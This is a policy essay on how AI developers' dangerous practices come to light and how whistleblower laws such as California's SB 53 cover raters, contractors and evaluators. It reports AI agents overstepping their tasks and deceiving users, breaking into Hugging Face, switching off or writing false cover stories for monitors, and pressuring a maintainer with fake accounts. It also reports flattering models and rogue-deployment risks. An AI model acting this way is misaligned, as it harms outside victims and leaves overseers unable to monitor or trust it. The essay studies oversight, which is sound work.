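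The *Washington Post* later found that warning signs went back further. In *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report that xAI at first told staff to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to make it, but had changed this rule by summer 2025. From spring 2025 onwards, one person who worked with the image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time.

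Most of the public learned of the problem around the new year, after xAI built its editing tools into the social network X. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors that Grok had made. Authorities in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations.

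People who handled Grok's outputs had therefore seen the behaviour more than six months before the scandal. xAI had hundreds of "AI tutors" labelling outputs, but for most of 2025 the team responsible for preventing major harms had only two or three people, too few to read what the tutors read. But specialists on X's safety teams had recognised the danger too. They repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images of children, and had trouble finding out whom to contact at xAI.

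Most of the *Post*'s sources were employees, not contractors. An xAI employee in California who told the authorities about illegal images would have the state's first tier of protection, but a freelancer doing the same work would not. But direct employment doesn't make such jobs secure. Tangermann notes in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users* that xAI laid off 500 workers.

### The people who labelled Meta's footage

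In February 2026, workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, told two Swedish newspapers that they had labelled video from Meta's smart glasses showing people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. Meta advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you". "We see everything – from living rooms to naked bodies," one worker said, as quoted by The Decoder.

The slogan resembles a misleading statement that a frontier developer might make about safety, although the risk here was not catastrophic and people can dispute whether the slogan was false. The labellers had the footage, and journalists could compare it with the company's promises. American consumers then sued Meta for false advertising. Their complaint alleges that using the AI features can send images and sound to Meta's servers and that Meta trains its models on them, according to Fortune (2026). Regulators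 in Britain and Kenya also began asking questions.

Sama's contracts typically included non-disclosure agreements, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw*. The workers had no way to flag footage that seemed to have been recorded without consent. Meta ended the contract less than two months after the story appeared, and on 16 April Sama told 1,108 employees they would lose their jobs in six days.

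Meta said Sama did not meet its standards but did not name them. Sama said nobody had told it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement accused Meta of retaliation, and Meta did not respond to that allegation. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove retaliation, because a company facing a privacy scandal has other reasons to change suppliers.

Whatever Meta's motive, the case shows how vulnerable such workers are. Meta's contract supported a large share of Sama's Nairobi workforce, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. When a developer drops a supplier, workers who never spoke to a journalist lose their jobs along with those who did. A labeller willing to risk their own job may not be willing to risk the jobs of a thousand colleagues, and an employer that wants them to stay silent can remind them of this.

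### Complaints about pay are not warnings of danger

Many public complaints by AI contractors concern how companies treat them. In August 2025 more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products for GlobalLogic and other staffing companies lost their jobs without warning, according to HR Grapevine's *Google AI contractors fired amid work conditions dispute* (2025). Workers said this was part of an effort to silence protests over pay and conditions. Fortune (2025) had earlier reported a complaint that managers were stopping GlobalLogic's staff from discussing pay. In one recording, a manager encouraged people to "share memes" but not things that felt negative.

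Neither dispute is evidence that a Google model is dangerous. Bad working conditions can still affect safety, because a rater who has three minutes to judge an answer will miss things, and a company may be training its safeguards on those ratings. But to show a danger, a rater would need examples of harmful answers that colleagues had approved.

US labour law protects employees, including GlobalLogic's staff, when they discuss their pay and conditions together, even without a union. A rater in California may therefore have a stronger right to complain about wages than to warn that a model could help someone build a weapon.

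### Where does California law leave them?

A self-employed tester has no claim under SB 53. LawAI points out that evaluation firms have no protection either, whether they report a danger or help the government investigate one. California's rules also apply only to employment contracts under California law, which excludes labellers in Nairobi.

Someone who works for a staffing firm in California is better protected than a freelancer, because they are an employee, though not the developer's. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code doesn't require the employer to be the one breaking the law. If a GlobalLogic rater told the attorney general that Google had broken SB 53, and GlobalLogic fired her for it, she could probably sue GlobalLogic. She would find it much harder to sue Google for ending its contract with GlobalLogic. If the danger she reported involved no violation of the law, this section wouldn't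 protect her, even if testing for that danger was her whole job.

California presumes that a worker is an employee, which strengthens LawAI's suggestion that a long, full-time contract might count as employment. A company that disagrees must generally prove that it does not control how the person works, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the person has an independent trade in that kind of work. A frontier developer would struggle to argue that testing its own models is outside its usual business. But the law makes exceptions for some professionals and for contracts between businesses. The tester would also have to win the dispute over employment status before a court considered the retaliation.

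Confidentiality clauses are weaker than many contractors probably believe. Federal trade secret law gives immunity to anyone, including a contractor, who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected breach of the law. The immunity doesn't cover warnings about dangerous practices that are legal, and it doesn't stop a company from ending the contract.

Newsom's experts, Bommasani and colleagues, call whether the law should protect contractors a central question. Their text is more cautious than some summaries, which describe them as recommending protection. They write that wider coverage may make companies more accountable but also costs more, because developers may need extra reporting channels and legal arrangements for people outside the company.

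Most of that cost probably comes from running the reporting channels. An internal hotline open to 12,000 raters would need staff to read the reports, many of which might be about pay. A rule against punishing contractors who honestly warn the attorney general would not require a hotline. The False Claims Act is a working model for such a rule, since it already forbids retaliation against contractors and agents as well as employees.

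### Could a cloud provider notice secret training?

Suppliers of computing power see none of the answers that raters read, but they know how many chips a customer is using and for how long. From this they can estimate the size of a training run:

operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × seconds

Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips from a cloud provider, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40 percent of their top speed. The developer would pass SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The provider knows which chips the developer rented and when, and can estimate the share of top speed from the electricity they draw. It could therefore help anyone other than the developer check whether SB 53 applies to a company, a problem California has not solved.

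The estimate can be too high if a customer is using the chips to answer users' questions, which doesn't count towards the threshold. A developer can also train a model with one supplier and fine-tune it with another, so neither sees the total. And a company that owns its data centres has no outside cloud provider to observe its work.

Cloud providers are much less able to see what a model is learning or whether the developer has tested it. Customers pay them to keep data private, and some chips can keep data encrypted even while processing it. Providers can see misuse mainly when it reaches beyond the customer's own systems. If an AI agent starts scanning other companies' networks, the provider may see the traffic or hear from a victim, but it could easily mistake the agent for a human hacker or the scan for an authorised security test. Software suppliers may also be unaware that an AI is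 involved. OpenAI told JFrog, which makes its package server, about a flaw in the server two weeks before it told the public about the Hugging Face break-in. JFrog could repair the flaw without being told that hundreds of AI agents had been exploiting it.

Cloud providers have a financial reason not to examine their customers too closely. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs until May 2029, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceX also owns xAI, an Anthropic competitor, so it might welcome trouble at Anthropic. But if it disclosed what one customer was doing, it could lose $15 billion a year and frighten off other customers. Unlike a labeller, a supplier of this size could threaten to cancel, and a developer short of chips would have to take the threat seriously.

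*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how countries could check each other's large-scale computing. It distinguishes between confirming that chips are being used as the operator declared and finding undeclared uses. Security features in the chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips and sensors that measure power could eventually help with both. Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced a serious attempt to fool it.

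Whistleblower programmes are among the options closest to ready, because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues warn that their effectiveness is unclear and depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A large secret training run would need data-centre technicians as well as researchers. The technicians might know only that a building the company had described as idle was drawing full power, but an inspector who heard this would know what to ask next.

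## What can outsiders detect?

How much outsiders can detect depends mainly on what the company lets them see. Some outsiders, such as an inspector acting on a data-centre technician's tip, have no working relationship with the developer. A few evaluators can use unreleased models, and government institutes often test a model shortly before its release. Everyone else has only the released product and whatever the company publishes.

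### Evaluators with access to internal models

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, the non-profit that later helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how their staff used those models. METR published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR describes it as the first industry-wide assessment of the risk that AI agents working inside these companies will act against their developers' intentions.

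METR examined whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but appeared far from able to keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

The report also documents 44 incidents in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention. It is easy to read this as 44 discoveries by METR, but METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives the sources:

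| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that companies shared | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies in the study, anonymously | 2 |

METR therefore found 18 of the incidents itself, about two in five. The companies had disclosed the other 26, all but two of them publicly.

These figures don't show how often agents misbehave. METR's tests turned up more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and it kept the ones that looked most interesting after a quick review. The published incidents depend on what each company chooses to write up, so a company that published nothing would have none on the list. None comes from Google or Meta, which probably reflects how much those companies publish more than how their models behave. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or catch.

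In 25 of the 44 incidents the agent both overstepped its task and did something deceptive, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR thought routine monitoring could have caught every incident. By October, however, OpenAI was reporting that agents it used internally had been able to switch monitoring off.

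METR ran its second exercise from August to October 2026, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages in May and attacked Hugging Face in July, so the episode fell between the two exercises. An evaluator who returns every six months can still learn of an incident later if the company kept the logs and hands them over.

Evaluators can also test a company's reasoning about risk. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, which assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on this point. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to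 such surveys. Anthropic's conclusion may still be true, and the review is not evidence that the company misled anyone. Challenging the claim in public required technical knowledge and took about three months.

Studying models and transcripts reveals little about managers' decisions. If an executive cancels next month's test, or approves a release after seeing that a safeguard fails, no agent's transcript will record it. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, search the training data for similar behaviour and interview staff. The interviews would probably reveal the most about managers' decisions. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

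### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests frontier models before release. In July 2026 its cybersecurity tests went wrong in much the same way as OpenAI's. AISI (2026) reports that models took unsanctioned actions against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says this caused no real-world harm. Abdullahi (2026), in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in total, by agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

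AISI identified the incident itself. Its report has a reference number dated 28 July and was public by 5 August, so disclosure took about a week. That is quick, but AISI was reporting on its own tests and did not need a company's logs. The tests could not show whether Anthropic had seen similar behaviour before, how its staff used Mythos 5, or how well it protected the model's weights.

An institute like AISI could be a valuable witness to one practice, releasing a model despite a known danger. If it tells a company in June that a safeguard fails and the company launches the model unchanged in July, the institute knows that managers had been warned, which few other outsiders could know. But where testing before release requires the company's consent, an institute that publicised such a warning might not be allowed to test the next model.

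### Researchers and users of released models

Once a model is public, anyone with an account can test it. METR has evaluated several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the developers' involvement. Such tests can be fast and cheap. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and on 31 January researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that it had refused none of 50 harmful prompts from a standard set, in tests that cost less than $50. The researchers could find this weakness from the model's answers alone, but they could not determine from those answers whether DeepSeek had tested the safeguards and released the model anyway, or had never tested them.

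Users find problems mainly because there are so many users. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and people soon posted conversations in which it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout. It then disclosed that some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but it had gone ahead because other tests and early users' reactions were good. Users had found the fault within days, but they had no way to discover the testers' warning themselves.

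Lawsuits can sometimes uncover such warnings, but slowly. In November 2025, seven suits accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). OpenAI had launched the model 18 months earlier. If the cases proceed, the plaintiffs can demand the company's documents. However, people can usually sue only after someone has been hurt.

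A user can also report a danger directly to the company, which may not act on it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit by a woman whose stalker allegedly used GPT-4o to write false clinical reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. She says OpenAI called her warning serious but left the stalker's account open. OpenAI said it was reviewing her complaint and had suspended the relevant accounts.

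Reports from the public also take a lot of sorting. Palisade Research's *Misalignment Bounty* invited people to submit clear, reproducible examples of agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. It received 295 submissions and gave awards to nine, or 3 percent. The rest were not necessarily wrong, since a report can be a valid warning without meriting a prize. But if each submission took two hours to check, the organisers would have needed about 65 hours of checking per award.

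### Journalists

GPT-4o is also a good example of what journalists can add. OpenAI launched it on 13 May 2024. Two months later the *Washington Post* reported, based on employees' accounts, that the company had squeezed its safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date and planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its staff.

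Testing the released model would not have uncovered this. The model may have been safe enough, but the company had allowed too little time to check. In principle, journalists can use leaks to uncover all six dangerous practices, including weak security and the use of unreleased models. But this only works if someone inside knows what happened and is willing to talk, so leaks can't reveal an incident that nobody at the company recognised. In the fraud cases, where the media did best on the largest frauds, reporters could also work from published financial accounts. AI companies have had no equivalent until recently.

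### Watchdogs who compare promises with conduct

SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which gives outsiders a commitment they can check. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, used public documents to make two complaints against OpenAI in 2026.

It made the first in February, within days of the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, for example to prevent them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, this was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. The Midas Project compared the framework with the system card and concluded that OpenAI had not put the required safeguards in place.

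OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world in completing tasks on its own. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who had read the relevant documents, saw no ambiguity.

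Anyone can form a view on what OpenAI had promised by reading its commitments. It is much harder for outsiders to settle whether the model had long-range autonomy, because part of the evidence is OpenAI's internal tests and expert judgements.

The second complaint, in September, is simpler. In May OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI promised to give every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project looked for the tiers in the system cards for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini reports that it found none. The complaint came less than two weeks after Astra's release, but about three months after the first system card without tiers.

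OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to serious risks, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. But that framework has no category for loss of control, according to the Midas Project, so the older assessments fill only part of the gap. The complaint looks strong on the published facts, though OpenAI might argue that it had assigned the tiers internally and had promised only to assign them, not to publish them.

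Neither complaint appears to have led to a penalty under SB 53. In February the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The state did sue OpenAI in November, but over the Hugging Face break-in, and the complaint's title page cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Xinhua reports that the state is seeking a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations. Ten months after the first Midas complaint, the public still has no official finding on whether OpenAI broke its promise.

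### How publication makes a practice checkable

Suppose a company skips its loss-of-control test on a new model. If it has no duty to publish anything, an outsider has to learn both that the company had planned the test and that nobody ran it. But if the company has promised to publish the result with every model, anyone can see on release day that it is missing. The number of people who could notice rises from perhaps a dozen employees to everyone with internet access, and outsiders can point out the omission without risking their jobs.

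Outsiders benefit from a published document only as far as its required contents go. A false risk tier looks the same as a true one, so a watchdog would probably not notice if a company published "tier one" without running any test. Catching this would take an employee who knew the test had not happened, or an evaluator with access to the records.

SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune. If OpenAI had written that it would assess loss of control "where appropriate", the September complaint would have had little basis. Even fairly specific wording left room for argument in the February dispute. Requiring companies to publish results would work better if the law or a regulator specified which ones.

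### Regulators who receive reports

Anyone can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services through an online portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Under the statute, the office "shall" review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public (text reproduced by Counsel Stack), so a member of the public has no guarantee that anyone will read their report. Other people can't check what the office did with it either, because the reports are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The office shares them with the legislature and the governor, but may remove trade secrets first (CalMatters, 2025). The first public summary is due in 2027.

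Most outsiders would also struggle to tell whether an event qualifies. A website owner who finds thousands of strange login attempts would need to know whether an AI agent made them, whose model it was, and whether the episode showed a higher catastrophic risk. Even Hugging Face's security team could not identify the model.

The attorney general has more power to investigate than the Office of Emergency Services. Rob Bonta's office announced a formal investigation of the break-in in September 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of the month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had made only 27 of them public, so someone using published sources could see at most a third of them.

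However, legal power did not give the state complete information. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Boone reports that OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

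The complaint also says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report says instead that an alert on the company's own systems led staff to the break-in. Both accounts might be true, depending on what counts as learning of the loss of control. An employee on duty that weekend could probably clear this up quickly.

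The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it to send reports and exchange messages with the office anonymously, in any official EU language. The tool is mainly for people with a professional connection to a model's developer, so it serves insiders more than the public. The Act also lets businesses that build products on someone else's model complain about its developer. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine companies that refuse. California's SB 53 gives the state's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power to test a model.

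### Why internal use is the main blind spot

Outsiders can use most of these channels only when a company releases something. A model that only the company's staff use has no customers to complain about it, no independent researchers probing it and usually no system card. SB 53 requires a public report on a new frontier model when the developer makes it available to others, not when employees start using it.

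*CA SB53* (LegiScan) requires large frontier developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But the company writes both the assessment and the summary, and it submits the summary in confidence. Watchdogs therefore can't check the summary, and officials who read it have no independent evidence to compare it with.

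Unless a company invites them in or someone leaks information, outsiders learn about its internal use of AI mainly when that use affects someone outside the company. A cloud provider may notice unusual traffic, or a victim may trace an attack. The Hugging Face break-in became public because the agents attacked a company with a capable security team that was willing to publish. If the agents had gone no further than OpenAI's package server, outsiders might never have known. The state's complaint alleges that OpenAI and third parties have since identified similar attacks by OpenAI's agents, including on foreign government databases that hold health information, but some of the victims may not have noticed.

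A company's most capable models are often the ones it has not released. Hundreds of millions of people can find faults in a released chatbot, but the only outsiders who can examine a stronger, unreleased model may be a few evaluators who visit twice a year.

Evaluators and a company's own staff may soon be able to detect less, because both rely on monitoring, in which software, often another language model, reviews an agent's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AISI, tracked the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor and found that many are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. METR's finding that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents may therefore not hold for the next generation of models. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI nobody can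 monitor undermines accountability. An investigator might obtain every transcript and still be unable to tell why an agent acted as it did.

### Why tips and outside checks need each other

Employees often have evidence that they can't prove to others, and the regulators who could use legal powers to confirm it don't know where to look. Suppose an engineer tells the attorney general that her company runs an unreleased model at weekends with its monitoring switched off. The state can then demand the monitoring logs for three particular weekends. The company would find it much harder to respond to that request with blog posts than to a request for all relevant records. A journalist given the same tip would have one anonymous claim and, most likely, a denial from the company.

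The size of the gain is easiest to see with the four steps of the detection chain. The percentages here are invented:

| | Exposure | Recognition | Report | Verification | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee with no outside investigator | 90% | 70% | 20% | 10% | 1.3% |
| Investigator with no tip | 2% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 0.8% |
| Employee who tips off the investigator | 90% | 70% | 20% | 50% | 6.3% |

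Together they are about three times as likely to expose the practice as when they work separately. The weakest step is then the employee's willingness to report, which legal protection could increase.

The law does not always allow employees to tell the people best able to check a technical claim. In November, anonymous employees told Axios that some internal models write false cover stories for the systems that monitor them. METR could test that claim if a company gave it the model and the transcripts. A newspaper could not, and the attorney general's office would probably need to hire experts. Yet SB 53's special protection does not cover a report to METR. METR says it belongs to California's Cybersecurity Task Force, so the state has at least one way to ask for its help.

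### Safe harbours and flaw reports

Outside researchers also take a legal risk. Companies' terms of service commonly forbid trying to get around a model's safeguards, which safety researchers have to do. The company may close a researcher's account, and the researcher may also fear being sued under anti-hacking laws.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes that companies promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on disclosure (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for such research (a technical safe harbour). To stop companies from favouring friendly researchers, an independent body such as a university could help decide who qualifies, or companies could offer a fair appeal against suspension.

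Someone seeking instructions for a weapon could abuse a safe harbour by claiming to do research, and companies need to be able to stop that. A safe harbour can deal with much of the problem by basing protection on what people do, not on their job titles. For example, it can require researchers to report flaws promptly, avoid harming other users and keep dangerous output private. Some risk remains, because a company may have to decide whether to block an account before it knows what the person intends.

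Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) suggests that researchers use a standard form, that developers run disclosure programmes covering more than conventional security bugs, and that a central body pass each report to every company it affects. A phrase that makes one chatbot explain how to culture a pathogen may also work on others. Telling only the first company would leave the rest exposed, and publishing the phrase would help people who want to misuse it.

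These proposals would mostly help outsiders get better at finding faults in released models, which they can already do. A central body might also notice that a company had received the same warning five times before an accident, which would be good evidence that the company knew of the danger. But a promise not to sue doesn't give a researcher access to a model that only employees can use. The company would have to grant that access, as four companies did for METR, or a law would have to require it.

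## How many people should the law protect?

An outside investigator often needs an insider's tip to know where to look, so it matters how many insiders can give one without losing their jobs. California already protects every employee who reports a breach of the law. The dispute is over reports of dangers that break no law, which SB 53 protects only when they come from covered employees. Critics want to extend this protection to all employees, to contractors, or to everyone who works with an unreleased model.

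### Why keep the group small?

Safety staff would send better-informed reports, as LawAI points out, which is mainly a reason for the attorney general to read their reports first. The other arguments for protecting only a small group concern harm to the companies.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI told the San Francisco Public Press that the aim was to protect the public while taking companies' worries about trade secrets seriously. Suppose an engineer sends the attorney general a 40-page design document to show that a model lacks a safeguard. The document proves the point, but it also explains how to build the model. If the law protected thousands of people who sent such documents, more copies would end up on government computers, where hackers might find them.

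This is a real drawback, but it isn't a reason to protect only safety staff. They know some of a company's most sensitive secrets, and SB 53 already protects their reports. Extending the existing rule to more people would protect only what they tell officials and managers, not what they tell journalists or competitors.

Gandhi also worried that employees might use the law unfairly. An engineer who expects to be dismissed for poor work might first warn a manager about a vague catastrophic risk, then call the dismissal retaliation. If a court accepted that the warning had contributed to the dismissal, the burden of proof would shift to the company. A company with thousands of potential claimants might hesitate to dismiss anyone who had ever raised a concern.

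The engineer would still need reasonable cause to believe the danger was real, and a company that had given the engineer bad performance reviews before May should be able to defend itself. US aviation law adds a small deterrent by letting the Labor Department make someone who files a frivolous complaint pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees.

Honest employees find it hard to prove retaliation. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she had objected to a risky product launch, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53's special protection probably wouldn't have helped her even if her job had qualified her for it, because her concerns included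 children's safety, and few harms to children would meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

Encode has supported broader protection than Gandhi's defence of SB 53 suggests. In June 2025 it was one of 22 groups that backed a federal bill to protect contractors as well as all employees, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Three months later, California's legislators narrowed the group that SB 53 protects. Gandhi may therefore have been defending a compromise that could pass rather than the coverage Encode would have chosen.

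### Why make it larger?

The Signals Network, a non-profit that represents technology whistleblowers, also signed the letter. Its programme director, Margaux Ewen, told the Public Press that the broadest possible definition of a whistleblower is always the most protective, for whistleblowers and for people affected by the technology. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that campaigns for transparency, complained that legislators had reduced the protected group to "only certain people that work in certain parts of an AI company". Both organisations had supported an early draft.

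Evidence of danger is scattered across a company, so a small group of protected people is likely to miss some of it. Protecting more people is not always better, though, because a wide rule could do harm if false reports buried the true ones.

A wide rule is also easier to understand. Luskin (2025) argues in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that companies will read SB 53's qualifications narrowly, which will make lawsuits slow and expensive. Luskin wants the law to protect people in every role, including contractors, consultants and external auditors.

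The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 shows how much the definition of a protected employee can matter. It protected employees of listed companies, but many people at such companies formally work for a subsidiary. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many of them because the employee worked for a subsidiary, according to the paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court held in 2014 that the Act also protected contractors' employees, so it took 12 years to settle who could use the law. These narrow readings of the Act may be one reason why Dyck and colleagues found no increase in reports by employees after it passed.

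The number of extra reports might be manageable. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports AI insiders, guesses in *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, its commentary on an early draft of the bill, that only "hundreds or low thousands" of people are in a position to report a catastrophic risk. That seems too low if the law covers raters, who probably number in the thousands. Few raters would see anything resembling a catastrophic risk, but some might mistakenly think they had.

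### How do other laws draw the line?

The table compares SB 53 with five other laws and bills. The third column shows what people may report when a company has broken no law.

| Law or bill | Who has protection | Dangers that break no law | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Covered employees (all employees for breaches of law) | Danger from a catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
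| SB 1047 | Employees, contractors, advisers, board members | Risk of serious harm | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| New York labour law | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | In force |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, freelancers, suppliers' staff, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants | Generally none, but the AI Act makes some dangerous conduct a breach | Has covered the AI Act since August 2026 |
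| US aviation law | Employees of airlines, aircraft makers and their contractors | Generally none, but safety rules are extensive | In force since 2000 |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees, independent contractors, former workers of both kinds | Failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Bill, still pending in August 2026 |

The entry for SB 1047 takes the phrase "serious harm" from the Public Press, which makes the bill sound broader than it was. The bill's term was "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or comparably grave harm. The bill would have protected many more people than SB 53, but not for reporting small hazards.

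New York passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, which takes effect in January 2027. According to the Public Press, the state will rely on its existing labour law to protect people who report dangers at AI companies. LawAI notes that this labour law covers a significant danger to even one person. Suppose an engineer in San Francisco and another in New York do the same job for the same company, and both learn of a lawful practice that could kill ten people. The New York engineer can report it to the state with protection, normally after trying to raise it with the company first. The San Francisco engineer can't, even as a covered employee, because ten deaths fall below California's threshold.

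The EU directive covers the widest range of people, including colleagues and relatives who might suffer for someone else's report. It protects only reports of breaches of EU law, not reports of danger in general. This limit matters less than it would in California, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. An employee in Paris who believes that managers ignored such a risk can therefore report a possible breach.

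The Public Press describes the federal laws for aviation, cars and railways as protecting reports of any safety hazard. The aviation statute's wording is narrower, because it refers to violations of safety rules and laws. But aviation has so many rules that a mechanic who finds a serious hazard can usually point to one it violates, which an AI engineer usually can't do.

Of the six, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would do most for AI workers in the United States. Under the bill, people could report to a regulator, the attorney general, any member of Congress or a supervisor. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, and no contract could force them into arbitration first. The bill would also protect reports of any security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, so an engineer who reported a weak password on a model's weights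 wouldn't have to show that anybody was likely to die.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. Sayidali and colleagues report that in June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave it a better chance of a vote. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), the House draft that would override state AI laws, also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers.

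Gitau and colleagues, who work for groups that want the Senate bill to pass, still find gaps in it. One is the wording about failing to respond appropriately to a danger. If managers had assigned two people to look into the danger, the company could argue that it had responded and that the employee who reported it was therefore not protected. The employee would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, which reduces this risk, but courts could take years to settle what "appropriately" means.

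The other gap affects outside evaluators. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, so it might not protect a researcher whose organisation tests a model without being paid by the developer. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone who has access, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or to safety information about it. This test has a clear advantage over SB 53's because it depends on what people can see rather than on their job titles. Evaluators, red-teamers and temporary engineers would qualify, but thousands of business customers with early access to a model might also qualify unless the law excluded them.

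### How much difference could a wider rule make?

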